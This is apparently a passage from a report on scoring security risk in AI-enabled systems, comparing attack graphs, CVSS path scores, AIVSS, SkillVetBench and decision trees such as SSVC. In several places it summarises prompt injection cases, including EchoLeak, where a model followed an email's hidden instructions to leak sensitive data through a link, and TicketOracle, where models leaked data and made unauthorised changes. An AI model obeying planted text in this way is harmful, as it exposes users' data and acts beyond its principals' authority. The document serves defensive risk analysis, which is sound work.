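A plain attack graph shows which attacks are possible but not how likely they are. In 2008, *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, by Wang, Islam and colleagues, proposed giving each step a probability, the chance that an attacker can and will carry it out once everything it requires is in place. The metric multiplies the probabilities of steps that an attacker needs together. For two alternatives, it adds the probabilities and subtracts their product, so that an attacker who could use both is not counted twice.

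In Wang and colleagues' example, an attacker at a workstation wants full control of a database server. One route to a nearby file server takes two steps, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, which gives 0.72. Another route has a probability of 0.1, so the chance of reaching the file server by either route is 0.72 + 0.1 − 0.072 = 0.748. Further along, the attacker has about a 0.87 chance of getting an ordinary user's access to the database server. But the last step, taking full control, has a probability of only 0.1, so the overall chance of success is 0.087. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the fraction of attackers who would succeed.

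The probabilities come from expert judgement or from converted CVSS scores. Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for NIST, convert a flaw's attack complexity into a probability of 0.2 for high, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for low. They don't explain these numbers. In one of their examples, an attacker must break into a web server (0.2) before attacking a database server (0.6), so the chance that both attacks succeed is 0.12. The database flaw has a CVSS score of 8.5, but it adds little risk in this network because it is hard to reach.

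A larger example includes employees' computers, which an attacker can take over if someone visits a malicious web page. Singhal and Ou give such a visit a probability of 0.8 and write that whoever uses the method must supply the number, perhaps after surveying how careful employees are. An analyst could also assign a probability to a model following a stranger's instructions, with the advantage that experiments like TicketOracle can measure how often this happens.

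The larger example also shows how this kind of analysis can help someone plan repairs in ways that a list of component scores could not. The database server starts with a 0.47 chance of compromise. Fixing the web server lowers that only to 0.43, while fixing the employees' computers lowers it to 0.12. Blocking those computers from connecting to the database has the same effect as fixing them and needs no patch.

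### A path score built from CVSS

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, use CVSS exploitability values instead of probabilities. They apply their method to a design for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. Their trees divide each attack into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which uses it. The calculation goes as follows:

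1. Each step gets an exploitability value from the CVSS 3.1 formula. The analyst copies the metric values from the CVE record of a similar flaw.
2. Where any one of several steps is enough, the highest value counts, because the attacker will choose the easiest. Where the attacker needs all of them, the lowest counts, because the hardest step sets the difficulty.
3. If most of the alternative preconditions have low attack complexity, the execution step gets low complexity too. Otherwise, including when there is a tie, it gets high complexity.
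4. The exploitability of the path is the lower of the values for the preconditions and the execution step.
5. The analyst adds the impact of the goal, once, and rounds up to the next tenth.

The paper's toy example has two alternative preconditions, with values of 2.8 and 1.6, so the preconditions count as 2.8. The execution step has a value of 2.1, which makes the path exploitability 2.1. The goal involves a high loss of confidentiality and no other harm, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The path score is 3.60 + 2.1 = 5.7, which the paper misprints as "Impact=0.56". The paper also refers to a "tie-free majority" for high complexity, although the preconditions are tied, with one low and one high.

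Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, but high complexity lowers the score, so the rule errs towards understating the danger. In the toy example, deleting the harder precondition would break the tie and raise the execution step's value to about 3.7. The path exploitability would become 2.8 and the score 6.4. The model would therefore wrongly give a higher score when the attacker has only one way in than when the attacker has a choice of two.

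Adding impact only at the goal is the best part of the method. Hijacking a user's session, for example, can lead to stolen records or to bad medical advice, but the hijacking is equally difficult in both cases, so the analyst can reuse its exploitability value and change only the harm. This also deals with the main problem in scoring EchoLeak, that the worst harm didn't belong to any single flaw. The method can easily include permitted features too, because a step that always works doesn't change the minimum. If the employee's question doesn't count as user interaction, the method would give EchoLeak 3.9 for exploitability and 3.6 for a high loss of confidentiality. The total would be 7.5, which matches NVD's score.

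The method works less well when one step removes an obstacle to the next. FIRST's example chain of two flaws scores 8.8 in version 3.1, but Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule gives 7.8, the second flaw's score by itself. The second flaw has a low exploitability value because it requires local access. The rule takes the minimum exploitability value, so it uses this one even though the first flaw already gives the attacker that access.

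### The healthcare results

Nagaraja and Bahsi scored 15 groups of attack paths against three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to them. Thirteen of the 15 scored 7.5. The exceptions were intercepting a web session (5.9) and flooding the model with prompts (6.5).

Mansour Bahar and Wazan had found that different attacks can look alike when scored singly, and Nagaraja and Bahsi had suggested that scoring whole paths would separate them. The results without defences don't support this, because the scores still cluster. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering to their choice of attacks, most of which work over a network and need no privileges, and to their assigning each goal one kind of serious harm. Their scoring rules also contribute. When several CVE records fit a step, they use the most exploitable one, and then they take the maximum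 over the alternative steps, so a single easy option is enough to push a value to the ceiling of about 3.9.

In the prompt injection path, an attacker could gain control of what reaches the model in any of five ways, but only the one with the highest value affects the score. That is taking over a user's machine, at 3.89, while the others range from 2.07 to 2.84. Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the trees still show where the problems are when the scores are equal. For prompt injection, the problems are users' machines and weak controls on prompts. For attacks on the orchestrator, the software that assigns tasks to tools, they are missing integrity checks and poorly separated data. Engineers can use this information, but it comes from the diagram, not the score.

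The scores do spread out once Nagaraja and Bahsi add defences, which they did in four combinations for each of these two paths.

| Defences | Prompt injection | Attacks on the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Main preconditions only | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| All preconditions | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Execution step only | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| All preconditions and the execution step | 5.3 | 5.3 |

For prompt injection, protecting only users' machines helps only a little, because the attacker moves to the next easiest option. Protecting all five preconditions, with measures such as stronger logins and tighter permissions, lowers the score to 5.3. Cleaning up and separating the text that reaches the model, while leaving the preconditions as they are, lowers it to 5.9. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the cost of each measure from 1 to 4. Some of the text measures are rated only 1 or 2, so those look like good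 value.

Requiring a person to approve high-impact actions gets the highest cost rating, 4, but doesn't lower the score once all the preconditions are protected. By then the preconditions are the hardest part of the path, and the score is a minimum that depends only on the hardest part. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage because it helps an organisation avoid paying twice for protection. They still recommend human approval as a last resort for dangerous actions. But the score can't reflect the reason for having a second layer of defence, which is that the first may fail.

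The drops in score are also assumed rather than measured. Nagaraja and Bahsi decide that cleaning up the text raises attack complexity from low to high, and the formula then gives a lower score. Llama's results in TicketOracle give some reason to doubt defences that rely on the prompt.

A more serious problem is that the five preconditions all involve a dishonest user, a hijacked account or machine, a stolen key or an intercepted connection. The sender of the EchoLeak email needed none of these. The healthcare tree places indirect prompt injection after the same five preconditions, but someone who can add text to an outside source that the assistant reads wouldn't need any of them either. The fall to 5.3 therefore overstates the protection that stronger logins and permissions would give against a stranger's text.

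### When one decision satisfies several steps

Suppose an attack needs five steps and each has a 0.8 chance of success. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33, while taking the minimum gives 0.8. Multiplying is correct if the steps are independent, and taking the minimum is correct if an attacker who can manage the hardest step can always manage the rest. CVSS exploitability values are not probabilities, but the same contrast applies to any rule that keeps only the hardest step.

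An attack through an AI component usually falls between the two. In EchoLeak, the model followed an email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive item, write it into a web address and use a form of link that the filter missed. An analyst might list these as three steps, but a model that follows the email will probably do all three. If three of the five steps depend on one decision and the other two are independent, the attacker has three obstacles to pass. The chance of success is then 0.8^3 ≈ 0.51, which is higher than the product of all five probabilities and lower than their minimum.

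Multiplication also makes the result depend on how finely the analyst divides the attack. Splitting one decision by the AI model into three steps lowers the score without making the attack harder. Singhal and Ou write that a longer path means a lower risk. That is reasonable for separate machines with unrelated flaws, but misleading when one AI model carries out every step in a single answer.

The choice of model creates the same kind of dependence. Suppose an attack needed both the direct data leak and the unauthorised change from the TicketOracle experiment. Averaged over the seven models, the leak succeeded in 53% of trials and the change in 71%, and multiplying these gives 38%. But every model that leaked data also made the change every time, so multiplying the two rates for each model and then averaging gives 53%. An attacker who succeeds at the first step is more likely to be facing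 a compliant model, and so more likely to succeed at the second.

Dependence between alternative routes has the opposite effect and lowers the attacker's overall chance of success. If two independent routes each have a 0.8 chance of working, the attacker has a 0.96 chance that at least one works. If both routes need the same decision from the same model, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.8. An analyst who counts every way of phrasing a request as a separate route will therefore overstate the danger.

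Wang and colleagues knew that their steps might not be independent and left the problem to future work. Singhal and Ou mention later methods that handle steps with a shared cause, such as when two routes both depend on breaking into the same server. An analyst could draw the AI model's decision as one node that several steps depend on, to avoid counting it more than once. But the analyst would first have to work out which steps depend on the same decision, and a list of flaws doesn't include that.

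### What an AI component adds to a graph

An AI component connects parts of a system that had no connection before. With Claude Desktop Extensions, for example, nothing written in a calendar could reach a tool that runs programs until a user gave the same assistant access to both. An assistant that reads from five sources and can call four tools creates up to 20 routes from a source to a tool, and a sixth source would add up to four more.

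*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes several typical routes. In one, outside content leads the model to misuse a tool, sometimes hours or days after the attacker planted the content. In another, the attacker uses one tool to set up an attack through a second, for instance by having the model write a file that the second tool later reads. Other routes pass from one agent to another.

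Researchers have started to adapt the older tools to AI agents. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), *ATAG* (2025) by Gandhi and colleagues extends MulVAL with rules for how agents interact and a database of weaknesses in language models. It uses facts that record which model each agent runs on and which weaknesses that model has. ATAG scores a whole path by the risk score of its final goal, much as Nagaraja and Bahsi count harm only at the end.

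A model's weakness is awkward to record as a fact, though. A firewall rule consistently allows or blocks the same traffic, but whether a model passes an attacker's influence from a calendar to a program runner can depend on how the attacker words the calendar entry. It also depends on the model, as TicketOracle showed, so some routes may open and others close when a vendor changes the model version.

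MulVAL's assumption that the order of steps doesn't matter may also be wrong. In the STAC experiment, a harmful request seemed more likely to succeed after a series of harmless-looking ones, whereas in an ordinary attack graph, earlier requests don't help an attacker who can already make the final one. A refusal that stays in the conversation can also make the next refusal more likely.

An analyst can avoid these difficulties by assuming the worst. MulVAL lets an analyst add an imaginary flaw to any program and see what an attacker could do with it. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, checking every single flaw took 12 seconds and every pair 273 seconds. For an AI component, the analyst would assume that the model obeys anything it reads, much as Brauchler advises reviewers to imagine an attacker in the model's place. This approach needs no probabilities and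 doesn't go out of date when the model changes. But it treats every route through the assistant as open, so it can't show which one an attacker is most likely to use.

### How well the predictions hold up

A graph can contain only what its builder knows about. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a tool that gathers facts about an agent from its prompts, configuration files, tool code, permission checks and approval steps, then traces routes from each entry point to each sensitive operation. Many of these routes overlap because the agent calls its tools repeatedly, so they have to be merged. The agent's own files are a sensible source, but some of the links that mattered in real cases were in other companies' products or other teams' systems. Without the Teams forwarding service, a graph of EchoLeak would have lacked the published route for getting data out. A graph of Cline's bot would have shown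 no route to the official releases if it had left out the shared cache.

A test of MulVAL on ordinary networks shows how much missing facts can harm its predictions. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared those predictions with the results of two professional teams who spent two days attacking 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations. A commercial scanner supplied the facts about flaws.

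| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Machines | Attackers gained full control |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The attackers took over machines that MulVAL had ruled out at more than three times the rate of machines it had marked as open. On all 34 machines that MulVAL had wrongly ruled out, the scanner had missed the flaw that the attackers used. Adding those flaws by hand corrected only seven of the predictions, because MulVAL also underestimated how much control the flaws would give. After Sommestad and Sandström corrected both problems, MulVAL predicted all 40 successes. When they counted any level of control as enough, it again predicted all 40 but also marked as open most of the machines that had survived.

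The test was harsh in some ways. The attackers had only two days, so some of the machines they failed to take over may well have been vulnerable. The networks were more out of date than most companies' networks. But a tool that marks nearly everything as open is little help in deciding what to fix first, and its full output of 495,360 attack paths is little help either.

Applications with AI components are likely to be harder to predict. No scanner can list a model's behaviours as completely as it lists outdated software, and many attack steps have no CVE record with a score to use. Nagaraja and Bahsi borrow scores from similar flaws and document their choices, but a flaw in one product may be a poor guide to how hard another company's assistant is to manipulate. They acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 can't describe some attacks on models well, such as running up costs or trapping an agent in a loop.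 Moving to version 4.0 would probably be less straightforward than they expect, because it ranks whole vectors and has no separate exploitability formula to put into their trees.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also didn't check their scores against attacks on a working system. Sommestad and Sandström's design would suit such a test. Testers would record the predictions first, then let skilled attackers try the system and compare the results with the predictions. If the system had an AI component, they would have to repeat the test after each change of model, since a route that failed with one version might work with the next.

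## Proposals for scoring and ranking flaws in systems with AI components

Drawing a whole attack path takes a lot of information, and many organisations will want something quicker. Several groups have proposed shortcuts for systems with AI components, including new formulas, named severity levels and short lists of questions. A good test of each is whether it rates a combination of weaknesses or only raises the score of one part. The forwarding page in the invented shop was dangerous because an assistant read strangers' messages, could look up accounts and could load images from that site. A method that raises the page's score just because the shop uses AI will also raise the scores of flaws that the assistant can't reach.

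### How AIVSS works

The most developed formula is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and the security company Spektion still gave that as the current version in mid-2026. The method is for AI agents, and it treats an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier" for ordinary technical flaws. The calculation has five steps:

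1. Score the flaw with CVSS version 4.0. AIVSS does not accept version 3.1 scores.
2. Rate ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1, and add the ratings to get a factor sum, F.
3. Choose a threat multiplier, T. It is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default), and 0.50 if nobody has reported a way to exploit it.
4. Calculate the uplift, which is (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T.
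5. Add the uplift to the CVSS score and multiply by a mitigation factor, M. It is 1.00 for weak or no defences (the default), 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

The formula is AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M, rounded to the nearest tenth. AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives people inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, and the agent gets these ratings:

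| Factor | What it covers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without a person's approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | How many tools the agent has and how powerful they are | 0 |
| Language | Taking its directions in ordinary language | 1 |
| Context | Using information about its surroundings to decide | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Acting differently on the same input | 1 |
| Opacity | Leaving no clear trace of why it acted | 1 |
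| Persistence | Remembering things between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Taking on different roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Working with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own instructions, tools or code | 1 |
| Sum | | 6.5 |

The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which makes the total 7.08 and the final score 7.1. This raises the flaw's severity rating from low under CVSS to high.

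The arithmetic is correct, but the last rating is doubtful. The method gives an agent a full point for self-modification if it can alter its tools or run code, and half a point if it can change only its instructions or settings. This assistant only drifts towards a new goal, so 0.5 looks right. That would make the factor sum 6.0 and the final score 6.7, which is medium. The choice of threat multiplier matters even more. The original ratings would give 4.7 if nobody had yet published a demonstration.

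### What the formula leaves out

By the test above, AIVSS mostly raises the score of one part, because its formula scores only one flaw at a time. An analyst who finds three minor flaws gets three higher scores, none of which shows whether an attacker could combine the flaws.

The worked example shows how this can mislead. The assistant has no relevant tools and works with no other agents, so the worst an attacker can do is still to make it give inaccurate answers. The score rises by five points anyway, because the assistant takes directions in ordinary language, remembers things and is hard to audit. These features may make the attack more likely to succeed or harder to notice, but they don't give the attacker anything new to steal or break.

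The rating for tools has the opposite problem. An agent whose tools can only read gets 0, the same as an agent with no tools. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ForcedLeak required only reading, so the factor that should reflect borrowed access would have added nothing to their scores.

Another part of the method, which comes closer to rating a combination, has the analyst count harm to every system the compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents when scoring the flaw in CVSS. For a prompt injection in a tool like Copilot, the score would include harm to the user's mail and files from the start. But an analyst who does this and then gives high ratings for tools and multi-agent work has counted the same connections twice.

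The formula also narrows the gap between the scores of two flaws with the same factor ratings and multipliers, though it keeps their order. At a factor sum of 6.5, for example, CVSS scores of 2.1 and 9.4 become 7.1 and 9.8. When the sum is 7.5 or more, as it is in seven of the ten worked examples, the default settings give even a trivial flaw at least 7.3. At a sum of 6.5, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would get 6.3, though the formula presumably isn't meant for flaws that do no harm.

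When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP rightly tells organisations to limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the original flaw. Such limits would have helped with Cline's issue-sorting bot, which could run commands it didn't need. But an organisation could reach the same conclusion by listing what the agent can do, without calculating a score.

### Arithmetic on ratings

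OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank flaws, but the gap between 5 and 6 need not represent the same increase in danger as the gap between 9 and 10. Analysts should therefore never average scores, and should treat two scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal.

The warning is sensible, but it also applies to the formula, which adds ten ordinal ratings as if half a point always meant the same thing. Giving an agent memory that lasts for one session raises the score as much as giving it a few tightly restricted tools that can change data, but nobody has shown that the two are equally dangerous. In the worked example, half a point on one factor was enough to move the score into a different band, even though crossing a band boundary is supposed to be meaningful.

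The mitigation factor, which is applied last, can also push the result below the CVSS score, which OWASP calls a "baseline risk floor". One example starts with a CVSS score of 9.4 and ends at 9.9. With strong defences it would end at 6.6, and no flaw with strong defences can score above 6.7. An analyst who overrates a single defence can therefore rate a critical flaw as medium. TicketOracle's written restrictions might have looked like a strong defence until a planted review got round them on one model.

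No one has yet validated the weights against real incidents. The document calls the lowest mitigation value "a provisional anchor" that the project will adjust as organisations report their results. It also describes a December 2025 survey as an external validation signal, but the respondents were the project's own contributors. Manipulation of an agent's goals ranked near the top of the survey's ten kinds of risk, yet it has the lowest score in the worked examples. The survey can't show that the formula is right, and the mismatch doesn't prove it wrong, because the examples depend on invented scenarios.

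The formula has also changed a great deal between versions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the agent's factor score before applying its multipliers. It reports a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 and an AIVSS score of 6.3. Under version 0.8, the same threat would score at least 8.9 unless the analyst claimed some credit for defences. Anyone who quotes an AIVSS score therefore needs to give the version.

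### A chain rating for single skills

SkillVetBench rates the skills that users install in AI agents, and it includes a rating for chains. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, have a language model read each skill and rate it from 0 to 3 on five questions:

- How easily could someone's text redirect the skill (I)?
- How sensitive is the data it handles (D)?
- How hard would its actions be to undo (A)?
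- How far could the harm spread (B)?
- How much more dangerous does it become when combined with other skills (C)?

The Skill Agentic Risk Score is (2I + 1.5D + 1.5A + 2B + 2C) ÷ 2.7 and ranges from 0 to 10.

The last question makes this more of a rating for combinations than AIVSS is, but it adds at most 2.2 points. A skill that is harmless alone but extremely dangerous beside another would therefore get a low score of 2.2. Adding the ratings works for a skill that is somewhat worrying in several ways, but not for one that is dangerous only because of what it makes possible. *When Safe Skills Collide* is about skills of this kind.

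The model reads one skill at a time, so its chain ratings also depend on guesses about which other skills will be present. The average rating was between 1.80 and 2.19 for every category of malicious skill and 1.00 for skills with no problem. These averages can't confirm Hossain and colleagues' conclusion that all the malicious skills contribute to chains, and the model never ran any of the skills, alone or together.

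Hossain and colleagues compared their score with CVSS on a set of 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills. The mean CVSS score was 1.84 for skills in the data-exposure category and 2.30 for those in the supply-chain category. Both means are in the low band, yet the model marked these skills as suspicious. Hossain and colleagues describe such skills as low under CVSS and high under their own score, but putting the published averages into their formula gives 5.1 for each category, which is medium by their bands.

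There are several reasons for caution about the low CVSS figures:

- The same model chose the CVSS values and gave the verdict of "suspicious". The two results are not independent opinions, and a model that misjudged a skill's impact would distort the comparison.
- The model's instructions fixed two CVSS metrics in advance, treating every skill as easy to attack across a network.
- The averages appear to include zeros, so a mean of 1.84 may not describe a typical skill.
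- CVSS rates flaws in software, whereas many of these skills are harmful by design. A low score for a malicious program may mean only that the analyst used the wrong tool.

The results also depended heavily on which model did the rating, with four models flagging between 35% and 95% of the vulnerable skills. The paper reports no false alarms on the harmless skills and a precision of 0.96, which can't both be right because precision is 1 when there are no false alarms.

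The public leaderboard shows a different pattern from the two low averages. Across 1,299 evaluations, CVSS rated 164 skills high or critical, while the new score rated only 48 that way. An AI-specific score therefore doesn't always produce more high or critical ratings than CVSS.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes rating what an agent did instead of what a component might allow, using a scale from 0 to 6 for the worst action in a record of the agent's behaviour. The top level is for sequences of actions that grow more serious, such as sending private material to an outsider and then deleting the evidence. That level does account for combined actions, but the scale needs a recorded attack, so it suits tests and investigations better than a list of unfixed flaws.

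The same work found that a panel of leading language models mostly agreed with the scale, but all tended to miss escalating sequences. This is another reason to be wary of chain ratings from a single model. A fixed program that applied the rules directly did not depend on the models' judgement.

### Six threats that only one method called critical

OWASP also publishes the OWASP Risk Rating, a method that is older and more general than AIVSS. It estimates how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, using several ratings from 0 to 9 for each. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, applied both this method and CVSS 3.1 to the threats it covered. The OWASP Risk Rating rated six threats critical, while CVSS rated four of those six high and two medium.

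The published ratings suggest that all six threats scored below critical because of two values the reviewers chose, not necessarily because CVSS underrates threats to AI systems. The reviewers rated every attack as highly complex and as requiring a user to do something first. With those two values, an attack can score at most 8.3 in CVSS version 3.1, even if it requires no privileges and does the greatest possible harm. One of the six scored 8.3, and changing its complexity from high to low would raise its score to 9.6, which is critical.

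The two threats that CVSS rated medium are critical under the OWASP Risk Rating because of their scores for loss of accountability, meaning how hard it would be to trace the attack to a person. The OWASP rating counts this as part of the harm, while CVSS has no metric for it. Both threats received the maximum score of 9. Without that score, their average harm would fall from high to medium, and their label from critical to high.

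Moia and colleagues call the scores their own interpretations, and they preferred CVSS for the rest of their analysis because they found it more objective. The older method can also produce odd labels. It rates one threat with 5.8 for both likelihood and harm as medium, but another with 6.5 for likelihood and only 3.8 for harm as high.

The comparison shows that two methods can disagree about the same threat, and SkillVetBench shows much the same about skills. Neither can establish which method is right. Researchers would need a record of actual attacks and the harm each one did to check which scores predicted that harm better. Neither comparison tests combinations of flaws. The reviewers rated each threat separately, and a method that gives higher scores to single threats may be no better at finding dangerous pairs.

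### Rating by the result of the attack

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems uses named levels instead of a number. It rates prompt injection by its security consequences, such as whether the attacker can take another user's data or act on that user's behalf, and by whether the victim has to do anything first. Microsoft assigns severity labels separately from CVSS scores, which helps explain how SearchLeak could be "Critical" and still score 6.5.

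This approach passes the test better than AIVSS does. The consequence comes from the whole attack, and an analyst can't judge it without considering what the model can read and how data can leave the system. That largely settles the argument over whether susceptibility to prompt injection is always serious, because its severity depends on the product.

The result is assigned only to the injection, so whoever is responsible for the other flaws gets no warning. The classification also suits finished products better than shared tools such as MCP servers.

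The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, has proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes its criteria as the capability a jailbreak unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. An organisation could use the scale to judge how badly a model's own restrictions have failed, but it does not rate the application around the model, where most of the other weaknesses in these attack chains are.

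### Ranking by decision

Some specialists would drop the calculation and ask directly what to do about a flaw. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, leads an analyst through a short decision tree. The version that CISA uses asks four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a working demonstration?
2. Could an attacker automate the whole attack?
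3. Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the vulnerable component?
4. How much would a successful attack harm the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from monitoring the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible. CISA publishes its answers to the first three questions for many CVE records. The notes on exploitation and "total" technical impact in the prompt injection records came from this method.

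A decision tree avoids the problem of adding up ordinal ratings. It also lets two analysts who reach different decisions see which question they answered differently, which they couldn't tell from AIVSS scores of 7.1 and 6.7 alone. OWASP's AIVSS team is drafting a version of SSVC for AI agents, to be used alongside the scores.

The first three questions concern a single flaw, so they miss how flaws combine, as a component score does. Only the fourth can take a combination into account. In answering it, the shop's staff could consider that the forwarding page gives a stranger a way to get customers' records out. But they would already have to know about that route, since the tree doesn't help them find it.

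In June 2026 the US government adopted a similar approach for its civilian agencies. Binding Operational Directive 26-04 requires them to fix high-risk flaws quickly "while deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities" (CISA, 2026). It combines a 2019 directive that set deadlines by severity, with 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high ones, and the directive that created the catalogue of exploited flaws.

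Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules* lists four criteria in the new directive: whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much technical harm would follow. CyberScoop describes the last as whether an attacker could take control of the system. According to Inside Privacy, the reasons for the change include AI's effect on how many flaws people find and how soon attackers use them.

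These criteria don't directly cover what a flaw makes possible elsewhere. The catalogue partly makes up for this because it can include flaws with low scores, such as the VMware logging flaw. But it adds a flaw only after an attack, and only if the flaw has a CVE number.

Attackers used three flaws together in October's Ivanti attack, but CISA apparently judged each one individually under the directive. It gave agencies longer to fix the file-writing flaw than the other two, although all three were in the catalogue and in the same exposed product. If CISA applied only the directive's four criteria, the difference in deadlines must have come from the criteria for automation or technical harm.

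For AI components, the hardest question is whether an attack can be automated. Anyone can automate sending an email or posting an issue, but the model may not comply. An analyst could fairly answer yes for Llama in TicketOracle and no for Claude Opus 4.6.

Better records would help with all of these methods. The CVE Program has advised its frontier AI pilot to record deployment conditions. For the flaws in Anthropic's Git server, the record could have listed a tool that writes files as a further requirement for running code. A team with both tools would then know to treat the flaws as urgent, and a team with only the Git server could wait. Readers could use such notes to see when a score is no longer a good guide, though the score itself would stay the same.

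### If every minor flaw becomes urgent

A security team that already struggles to keep up with new vulnerability records could fairly object that these proposals will make its work harder. If every minor flaw gets a higher score because it might be part of a chain, the ranking hardly changes and no flaw stands out.

AIVSS shows that the concern is real. Under CVSS, three of its ten worked examples are critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. Analysts are supposed to treat scores in the same band as equal, so seven of the ten tie for first place. The examples illustrate serious risks, so a real list would probably be less extreme, but an organisation with a powerful agent could still find that almost all its flaws score high.

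The best reply is that only flaws within reach of the AI component need a new score. For the shop, these are flaws in whatever the assistant reads, the tools it can call and the places its output goes, including the approved image sites. The forwarding page is on one of those sites, so it needs a new score. A flaw of the same severity in the shop's payroll system, which has no connection to the assistant, keeps its old score.

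This reply works if the organisation draws the boundary correctly. A quick review of Cline's bot could easily have missed the shared cache that connected it to the release process. A useful review therefore has to include any storage the AI component shares with other programs, as well as the tools it calls. Reachability will also produce false alarms, as the automatic check in *When Safe Skills Collide* did.

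Even so, this kind of review produces a much shorter list, and it can lower a flaw's priority as well as raise it. If the assistant can read only public web pages and can't send anything out, a flaw it can reach may not matter much.

OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever an organisation adds an agent, tool, model, memory store or outside connection, and it advises assessors to look for risks that appear only when components interact. That advice may be more useful than the formula. *Beyond the Mandate* applies a similar idea by scoring the same payment threat under different arrangements of agents while leaving the threat's CVSS score unchanged.

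The organisation that uses the software has to do much of this work. Large companies may manage it, but a small business that bought its AI assistant from a vendor probably can't. The vendor would have to state what the assistant can read, which tools it can call and where its output may go.

### The options compared

The proposals give an organisation four options, which it could combine. It can keep component scores and add a chained score, as FIRST's guidance allows. It can rescore existing flaws when it adds an AI component, using either CVSS's environmental metrics or AIVSS. It can score the whole path, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do, or rank flaws by decision.

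The last column applies each option to the shop's forwarding page. The figures use CVSS 3.1, start from the assumed score of 6.1 for an open redirect, and don't count opening a customer's message as user interaction.

| Option | Does it rate the combination? | What it requires | Main weakness | The shop's forwarding page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep component scores and add a chained score | Yes, but only the vulnerabilities in it | Someone who has already found the chain | Permitted features have no score to include | Stays at 6.1; the chain scores up to 9.3 if the shop counts prompt injection as a second vulnerability |
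| Rescore when an AI component is added | With environmental metrics, if the analyst knows the route; with AIVSS, mostly not | A list of what the component can reach, updated after each change | Can push too many flaws into the top bands | Rises to 9.3 with environmental metrics |
| Score the path | Yes, including permitted features | A diagram of the system and a value for each step | Misses any link that the diagram leaves out | Stays at 6.1; the route to customers' records scores 7.5 |
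| Rank by decision | Only through the question about harm to the organisation | Honest answers to a few questions | Doesn't help anyone discover the route | Can probably wait under CISA's four criteria; urgent under SSVC if the shop knows the route and considers the records vital |
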